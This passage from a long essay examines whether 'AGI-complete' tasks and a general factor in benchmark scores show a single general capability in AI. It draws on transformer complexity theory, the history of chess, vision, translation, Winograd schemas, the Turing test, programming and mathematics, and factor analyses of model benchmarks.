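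Another participant suggested a geometric series as a model, and it shows how a sharp boundary can coexist with smooth progress. Suppose a system starts with one idea, and each idea leads on average to r more. If r is 0.5, the ideas eventually add up to 2. If r is 0.9, they add up to 10, and if r is 0.99, they add up to 100. At r = 1, the total grows without limit. This boundary is exact and follows from the mathematics, not from anyone's choice. The gap between a system at 0.99 and one at 1 becomes infinite only if the rounds continue forever. After fifty rounds, the first has about 40 ideas and the second has 50.

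### General and universal

A similar dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that people use the phrase for human intelligence, which is highly specialized and only feels general. He said humans are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces every finite system to specialize somewhat, but he argued that the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both brains and AI foundation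 models "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it impressive that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, present his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they consider far from obvious, this is irrelevant because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

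Much of this disagreement is about what words mean. Suppose Carlsen carried out a chess program by hand, taking one minute over each position. If the program examined a million positions per move, each move would take him nearly two years. He can match the program in Hassabis's sense, which sets no limit on time, but not in LeCun's, which counts the limits people really have. Both could accept the arithmetic. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but said "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

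LeCun and Hassabis disagree about how much people can learn, in a realistic time, that evolution never prepared them for. Chess is poor evidence for LeCun's view, because people can learn the game even though machines play it better. Hassabis's examples of science and the Boeing 747 are better evidence of wide adaptability. But they are all things that people managed to do, and as Goldfeder and colleagues say, we can't perceive our own blind spots. Turing-completeness doesn't settle this disagreement, because it concerns which programs a system can run, not which ones it can find by learning.

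Hassabis's remark about foundation models is easier to check, because theorists have worked out what the architecture behind most of them can compute.

### Five cups and n swaps

Five identical cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and someone swaps two cups at a time, n times. Anyone who follows the cup holding the ball can say where it ends up. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, is then given the list of swaps and asked to answer immediately.

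To produce each token, a word or part of a word, a transformer passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. Theorists compare this with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of every length, while the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the length. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or outputs whether most of its inputs are 1. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without generating intermediate tokens inside TC⁰.

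The cups problem probably lies outside TC⁰. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain that tracking five objects through any list of swaps is complete for NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right answer in a single pass for lists of every length.

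There is a reason for using five cups. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a network can find by counting the whole list in parallel. With three or four cups, the order of the swaps matters, but a fixed number of rounds of counting still gives the answer. With five cups, this method fails, for the same algebraic reason that no general formula solves fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots.

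The class also has real reductions, which AGI-completeness lacks. Merrill and colleagues turn the cups into chess by placing a rook and four queens on a board and replacing each rearrangement with a fixed sequence of moves that shuffles the five pieces in the same way. The translator handles each rearrangement separately, without using the pieces' positions, so it does none of the tracking itself. A system that can follow chess moves written as pairs of squares can therefore follow the cups. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also notes that every other tracking task in this family converts into tracking five or more objects.

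### What writing things down changes

The limit disappears if the model is allowed to write down the ball's position after each swap. The limit arises because, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes, each update pushes the model's record of the situation into a deeper layer, where the shallower layers can't use it. A written token returns to the bottom of the network as new input, so the model has to work out only one swap at a time.

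*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how much writing out intermediate steps adds to a slightly idealized transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cups problem and any other problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate every Turing machine. Hassabis's description therefore fits a foundation model that writes out its work, but not one that answers at once.

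*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the boundary on small transformers. The models had to combine up to 128 random rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were right every time. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about what guessing would give (1.7 percent). Models trained to answer without writing out intermediate results could keep track for about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

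However, the boundary that He and colleagues observed did not quite match the theory. They also used a task that combines rearrangements of four objects with a simple counter, which a fixed number of layers can in principle solve at every length. Without written steps, their models got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128, because training didn't find the solution. These models succeeded fully only on tasks where the order of the steps made no difference. The larger Qwen3 language models scored at most 3 percent without written steps, even on lists of four rearrangements and on tasks that fall on the easy side of the theoretical boundary. These low scores reflect a failure to learn a method, so they are not evidence about TC⁰.

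The same caution applies to results from vision models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) showed leading models videos of three cups being swapped five times, and the models did no better than chance. But three cups are below the theoretical limit, and the models often misperceived which cups had moved. A model that Liu and Lee trained to write out the objects' paths got more than 90 percent right.

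The theoretical limit is also about handling every n, and in practice n is never very large. Neighboring swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, and so on, so eight swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten. Using a construction of this general kind, Merrill and Sabharwal calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that 32 layers are enough for inputs of length 107 and 80 layers for about 440,000, or four extra layers for each doubling of the length. No street performer would make too many swaps for an 80-layer transformer to track, though training isn't guaranteed to find the right weights.

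Some problems seem to need far more sequential work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if it can't be solved even when the number of layers may grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem doesn't meet this stricter standard. Predicting a cell in the nth row of Rule 110 does, on the standard assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be parallelized efficiently. Liu and colleagues think the same holds for simulating colliding particles and for answering mathematical questions in general. They acknowledge that inherent seriality applies only to the general problem, and that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice or give a close enough answer.

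### Where the boundaries fall

These boundaries are fully structural, though the one for transformers depends on the type of system. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network with one layer, which carries a running record from one input to the next, can learn to combine rearrangements of five objects.

None of the boundaries separates tasks that seem to need general intelligence from tasks that don't. Sorting a long list and multiplying two enormous numbers are both in TC⁰. Following a ball under five cups is probably outside TC⁰, although people and some animals do it without effort. The cellular automaton Rule 110 is computationally universal but can't hold a conversation. Translating a novel may well require long chains of dependent steps, since a sentence in chapter thirty can depend on a lie in chapter two, but so does keeping a running bank balance when each day's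 fees depend on the day before.

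## What happened to the tasks once called AI-complete?

Theory doesn't establish which tasks need general intelligence, but decades ago people listed tasks they thought did, and machines have since done much of what is on those lists. Calling a task AI-complete was in effect a prediction about the first machine to do it well. If the necessity claim was right about the task, that machine should have been generally intelligent, and if the equivalence claim was right, it should soon have managed the other tasks too.

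### Chess, pictures and sentences

Chess was an early case in which this kind of prediction failed. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter was more explicit in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which couldn't even play draughts, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second.

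Researchers have both underestimated and overestimated the difficulty of vision. In 1966 a group at MIT set a large part of the problem as a summer project. By 1991 the Jargon File listed human-level sight as AI-complete. The first programs to rival people at any broad visual task were narrow ones, built to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet. In 2015 a Microsoft network failed to include the right category among its five guesses for 3.6 percent of the photographs, while a researcher who had practised the task got about 5 percent wrong. The network could produce only category names, so it could identify a dog's breed but not what the dog was doing. Language models that accept pictures now describe whole scenes, but no system yet meets the Jargon File's standard. The leading models that Liu and Lee tested in 2026 couldn't follow a ball under three cups.

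The argument that translation is AI-complete goes back to 1960, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early full-time researcher in the field, considered the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and thought the idea of supplying one absurd. Google switched to neural networks for translation in 2016, and in 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that raters scored their system's Chinese-to-English news translations as highly as those of professionals. Those raters had judged one sentence at a time, and when other researchers repeated the comparison with whole articles, raters preferred the human translations. These systems could only translate, and nobody had tried them on anything like translating a novel for publication. General language models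 have since caught up with specialized translation systems and often passed them.

### The pronoun puzzles

Winograd schemas are a clearer test of the label "AI-complete," because their creators said beforehand what success would mean. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed them around 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50 percent.

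*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective written partly by people who had built the test, describes two beliefs behind it. The first was that a system could solve the schemas only by reasoning with common sense. The second was that such a system would also know a great deal more and be able to learn the rest. These beliefs are close to the necessity and equivalence claims.

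At a 2016 contest to solve pronoun puzzles, no program did much better than chance. The first clear improvement was a score of 57.1 percent in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Scores on the standard set then reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. These later systems were language models that researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then trained further on pronoun puzzles. The November system could choose which of two nouns a pronoun referred to, but it couldn't hold a conversation or explain its choice.

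Kocijan and colleagues conclude that both beliefs were false. They had assumed that a machine must resolve the pronoun as people do, by using knowledge about sizes and containers. They also doubt that a model can use what it learns about containers from pronoun puzzles for anything else, such as planning how to load a van. The test also covered only some uses of pronouns. It left out sentences such as "I hiked for an hour and it tired me out", where no earlier noun names what "it" refers to.

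Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 Hofstadter, whose guess about chess had been wrong, wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the test's builders, that the challenge would attract clever engineering tricks that didn't address the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, told the organizers that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. The first system to do much better than chance was the work of a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, who later wrote the retrospective with the organizers.

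### Five minutes of small talk

Yampolskiy's proof centers on the Turing test and depends on the judge being free to ask anything. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-way version with 284 students and paid volunteers. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with handwritten rules, 23 percent of the time.

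GPT-4.5 did this well only when instructed to play a 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. When instructed only to pass for human, it won 36 percent of its games.

The interrogators were free to ask anything, but they made small talk in 61 percent of games and probed the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something tended to be right, so a language model has to hide much of what it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence. The first system to pass was a general one, but a typical game lasted eight messages, which gave it little chance to show general capability. A scripted chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had already persuaded a third of the judges at a London event in 2014 that it was human by posing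 as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

### Programs from descriptions

In 2022, Latent Space wondered why turning a written work ticket into code felt AGI-hard. Programs could already do a small version of this task. In 2021, OpenAI had presented Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. Given a short description of a function, Codex wrote a correct one on its first attempt in 29 percent of 164 exercises. In 2023, GPT-4, which was not specialized for code, solved 67 percent. Later that year, researchers tested language models on real problem reports from open-source projects, and the best model fixed 2 percent. Whether programming from a description was largely solved or hardly begun in 2023 therefore depended on the kind of description.

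The same difficulty affects the newer figures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, and 53.3 percent on the main part of FrontierCode, another coding test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 67 points on an index of coding agents, three behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Test makers write harder tasks when models master the old ones, so the leading score can stay near the middle of the scale while the models improve a great deal. Scores near 50 percent therefore don't show that machines can do about half of programming.

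Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that the remaining difficulty is in describing the task. A machine working unsupervised from a loose specification may satisfy the wording but miss the purpose, and writing a precise specification can take more work than writing the program. Kruer reports that a typical processor project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every one who designs it. Kruer also points out that software firms still hire programmers who would score far below the models on the usual tests. This is consistent with the tests leaving out a large part of the job, though the evidence is indirect because firms are slow to change how they hire. Programming probably seemed AGI-hard because it requires working out what the person who requested the work meant.

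### Research mathematics

According to Ruthenis, inventing a new field of mathematics requires the general algorithm. The leading mathematician Terence Tao has said something similar about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

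The best-known measurements come from FrontierMath, a set of original math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest level, Tier 4. Each typically did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) writes that the best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 opened in July 2025. Epoch suggested on its website at the time that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

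Scores rose quickly, but in several steps. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the problems in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38 percent. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 problems and dropped 7, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83 percent of the corrected set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, which might have inflated its results. There was no sign of this with GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others.

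Tier 4 problems have known answers. For open problems, Tao has complained that nobody knows the success rate, because people announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom respond in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a fixed list of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. A model works alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must produce a proof that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3 percent), and four other models settled none. A low score was to be expected, since Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting problems that earlier AI systems had left unsolved. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's results within mathematics range from almost full marks on Tier 4 to almost nothing on these open problems.

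On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields, so a model could settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

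### Did the tasks fall together?

| Task | First system to do some version well | Narrow or general solver | Result | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | Narrow | Beat the world champion | Every other task |
| Image understanding | ImageNet networks, 2015 | Narrow | 3.6% error, against about 5% for a person | Saying what is happening in a scene |
| Machine translation | Neural translation systems, 2016–2018 | Narrow | Level with professionals on single news sentences | Whole documents |
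| Winograd schemas | Fine-tuned language models, 2019 | Narrow use of a broadly trained model | 90.1% | Conversation, explanation, common sense in other settings |
| Programming from a description | GPT-4, 2023 | General | 67% of short exercises | Real projects and vague requests |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5, 2025 | General | Chosen over the human in 73% of games | Longer conversations and expert judges, both untested |
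| Research mathematics | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | General | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 66 of 68 selected open problems |

The necessity claim is false for four of these tasks in the form machines first did them. Narrow systems won at chess, sorted photographs, translated news sentences and resolved pronouns. General systems were the first to do the other three, but that doesn't prove the tasks required them. By 2023 the large companies were putting most of their effort into general models, so a general model was likely to be first at almost any task.

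The tasks were also not solved at the same time. Eleven years separate the ImageNet result from the Tier 4 result, and the early successful systems were useless outside their own tasks. Nobody could have turned the 2015 image network into a translator with minor changes. These facts count against the tasks being equivalent, though the dates are not firm because each depends on the chosen standard of success. Programming, for example, could be dated anywhere from 2021 to some year still to come.

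The way the later tasks were solved is better evidence of a shared capability. Language models came to handle translation, pronoun resolution, conversation, code and mathematical proof. Most of these models were built on the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translation. By 2026 a single model could do all five tasks respectably and could also describe pictures. The Turing test is the most striking case, because OpenAI hadn't built GPT-4.5 to pass it, and adapting the model took only a few paragraphs of instructions.

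GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in March 2025, and that July the best model scored about 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. Getting from there to 97.6 percent took more than a year and several generations of models. It would be unfair to count this against GPT-4.5's general capability, since hardly any human could do Tier 4 problems either. Failing the three-cups task is a fairer complaint, because a small child can follow the cups. The ranking of the leading models also varies by task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of every other model in mathematics but slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

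The later tasks certainly share a method, but that doesn't make them equivalent, because solving one with it need not help solve another. Developers found a procedure that works wherever there are plenty of examples to learn from or an automatic way to check answers. This would explain much of the order in the table without appealing to general intelligence. Millions of translated sentences were available early, and so were labeled photographs. Mathematics became much easier to train on once computers could check the results.

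People who otherwise disagree accept some version of this. In a reaction to the Riemann proof quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Kruer regards pure mathematics as the best possible case for AI agents, because a theorem already states exactly what would count as success, but thinks most work will never be so well specified. On either view, the important line runs between tasks with checkable results and tasks without them. The label AI-complete was meant to draw a different line, since a task like planning a wedding can be hard to grade without requiring rare intelligence.

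### "It was never AGI-complete"

Once a machine has done a task, people often say that the task never needed general intelligence. As the computer scientist Larry Tesler put it around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Careful writers do this too. Kocijan and colleagues contrast Winograd schemas with draughts, chess and Go, which they say nobody believed to be essential to an intelligent agent. That may have been the general view by the time Deep Blue won, but Newell, Shaw and Simon didn't hold it in 1958, and neither did Hofstadter in 1979.

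When a machine solves an AI-complete problem, that problem loses its label and the others remain unsolved. By contrast, a fast method for one NP-complete problem would provide a fast method for all the others, and they would all keep their labels because those rest on proofs.

Still, the reply is often correct. If a narrow program can do a task, the task never needed general capability, even when it was first labeled AI-complete. Withdrawing the label admits an error, and the person withdrawing it needs to explain that error in terms that also apply to tasks no machine has done. The Winograd retrospective does this well. It concludes that the test's creators inferred how a machine must work from how people work, and Hofstadter had given a related warning eight years before programs solved the schemas. Bar-Hillel made the same inference about boxes and pens, and so did Shapiro about language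 and encyclopedic knowledge. Anyone who accepts this diagnosis also has to trust those other labels less, including those on unsolved tasks.

Kocijan and colleagues also suggested replacing the old test with one that asks a system to answer free-form questions about a long document or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both every day, so the new tests could fail as the old one did.

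If the only evidence that a task was mislabeled is that a machine did it, then "AGI-complete" just means "not yet done". The claim that such tasks require general capability becomes untestable, because every counterexample is removed from the list. A milder reply is that machines have done only a restricted form of the task. This is fair for vision, since the Jargon File specified human-level sight and never mentioned sorting photographs. It is much less fair when nobody described the full task until machines had done the restricted one.

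The Riemann hypothesis is a current example. Yudkowsky says it was the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, also helped to write the Winograd retrospective. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he denies that the proof means AGI has arrived, because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. The argument is weaker than it sounds, since doctoral students also need months of guidance and nobody doubts their general intelligence. But later events could answer it, if a model proved a comparable theorem alone. The two conjectures that Astra settled without help are a small step in that direction. If an unguided proof arrives and critics reply that mathematics never needed general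 intelligence, they will need to say which tasks do.

People can avoid this argument by agreeing on the standard in advance. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their original rules require each judge to question every candidate for two hours, so GPT-4.5's five-minute success doesn't settle the bet.

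## Does one general capability explain performance across tasks?

By 2026 a single model could translate, write code and prove theorems, but the history of these tasks can't show whether they all depend on one ability. If AGI-complete tasks depend on one general capability, models that do well on one should also do well on the others. The scores of hundreds of models show this pattern on the tests that researchers commonly use, and the correlations are stronger than among people, but it is much harder to say what causes them.

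### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests, four of which correlate as follows:

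| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | US history | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Health | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

All of these numbers are positive. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and GSM8K consists of school math word problems, yet models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same pattern in people's test scores and proposed that a single general factor, called g, explained it.

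Principal component analysis measures how well one number per model summarizes all its scores. The first principal component is the weighted average of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For the four tests in the table, it captures 83 percent, compared with about 25 percent if the tests were uncorrelated and 100 percent if they were perfectly correlated. If every pair of k tests has correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so high correlations guarantee a large share.

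Factor analysis is a closely related method. It sets aside variation specific to each test, including luck, and looks for a few common influences that could account for the rest. A general factor is an influence that raises scores on all the tests. The two methods divide up different quantities, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Researchers often decide how many components or factors to keep by shuffling each test's scores among the models many times. They keep only the components or factors that are larger than the shuffled scores usually produce.

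Both methods measure only differences between models. A first component that explains 90 percent of the variance means that the models rank in nearly the same order on every test, which could be true whether they are all excellent or all poor. Gignac has argued elsewhere that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of positive correlations rather than to a level of ability. By that definition, a population of very weak models could have artificial general intelligence.

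### A strong factor in every sample

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among the twelve tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. They had expected four broad abilities beneath it, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which is also the basis of one definition of AGI. That structure produced impossible values when they fitted it, so they replaced it with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor is clear, but the revised structure needs testing on new models because they chose it after looking at the data.

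Part of the gap between models and people exists because luck affects models' scores less. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted. Among the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

Epoch AI found a similar level of agreement on newer and harder tests. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The notes on method give the last two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

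This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sums up each model in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then predicts a score of σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. Because every benchmark shares some models with others, the method can compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks.

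The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. That is a good fit for one number per model. However, the method assumes a single capability from the start, which the researchers acknowledge isn't strictly true.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found the same pattern in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which analyzed 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with fewer than a quarter of the possible scores available. Two numbers per model were enough to describe most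 of the table, and a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of about four points.

Researchers disagree more about what remains after the first factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The comparison with random data again supported a single factor. But when Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one, though only with linear methods, which had the smallest errors. Three factors did worse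 than one with decision trees. One factor is therefore a good approximation, but it may miss a little structure.

The general factor may also have weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer analyzed each generation of models separately on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, as developers began to build models that reason at length or use tools.

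However, the earlier group had eight models and the later group only four. In Krakauer's shuffling test, unrelated scores from seven models gave a first component that explained 64 percent or more of the variance about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. The later figure is therefore too uncertain to show that the factor has weakened, or even that those four models have one. A second comparison, on five tests with seven models in each group, shows a fall from 92 to 77 percent between March 2024 and the following September, which is somewhat better evidence but still weak. Correlations can also fall because models approach full marks on a test, which leaves little variation to correlate.

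### Release dates, size and repeated tests

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, and this alone would produce correlations between tests. Epoch AI cites a test of long tasks with results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. If release date accounts for half the variation in each of two tests, and the rest is unrelated, the tests will correlate at 0.5. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation, depending on the test.

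Researchers can correct for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. When Krakauer did so for 19 models on five tests, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu made a similar correction, and the largest of three factors fell from 74.5 percent of the shared variation to just under 60. Release date therefore explains a good deal of the general factor, but not most of it. Zhu adds that the correction removes real progress along with the trend, so the corrected figures could understate how much the tests have in common.

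Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters (the values learned during training). Kearns concludes that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for scale.

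That conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the one among human tests, and in Kearns's data size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and rescales the scores, replaces the dominant factor with two large factors and a smaller one. The rescaling seems to be responsible, because a version that rescales the scores in the same way but leaves out size gives almost the same split. It is also unclear whether size should be corrected for. If larger networks have more of a single general ability, removing the effect of size removes part of that ability, much as correcting for muscle mass would remove part of physical strength.

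Other causes of correlation are harder to control for. Most language models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Many are modified copies of one another, which is why Ilić and Gignac cut an initial list of 3,862 models to 591. Their twelve tests also overlapped. Nine came from one large collection of exam questions, and the three that measured specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were nearly the same test. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests usually produces a stronger general factor.

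Some of the studies also share their sources. Haznitrama and colleagues took their scores from Artificial Analysis, as did Zhu. Ilić and Gignac used models from the website Hugging Face, as did Kearns. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate samples would have been.

### Deep and contingent worlds

If a general factor remains after every correction, there are two possible reasons for it, which Greg Burnham describes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities,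 so developers work on all of them.

AI has at times looked like each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialized systems at many language tasks.

Deep and contingent worlds would produce much the same correlation matrix, but the difference between them matters a great deal for the equivalence claim. In a deep world, a system that became good enough at translating novels would also become a better therapist, whereas in a contingent world it would do so only if someone trained it for therapy too.

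In Epoch's data, the first component captured about half of the variation between models, and Burnham looked for a clue in what it left out. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating computers and doing office work but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham couldn't tell what this combination meant until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

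Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. One would expect this in a contingent world, where every improvement requires separate work. Ho, Denain and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

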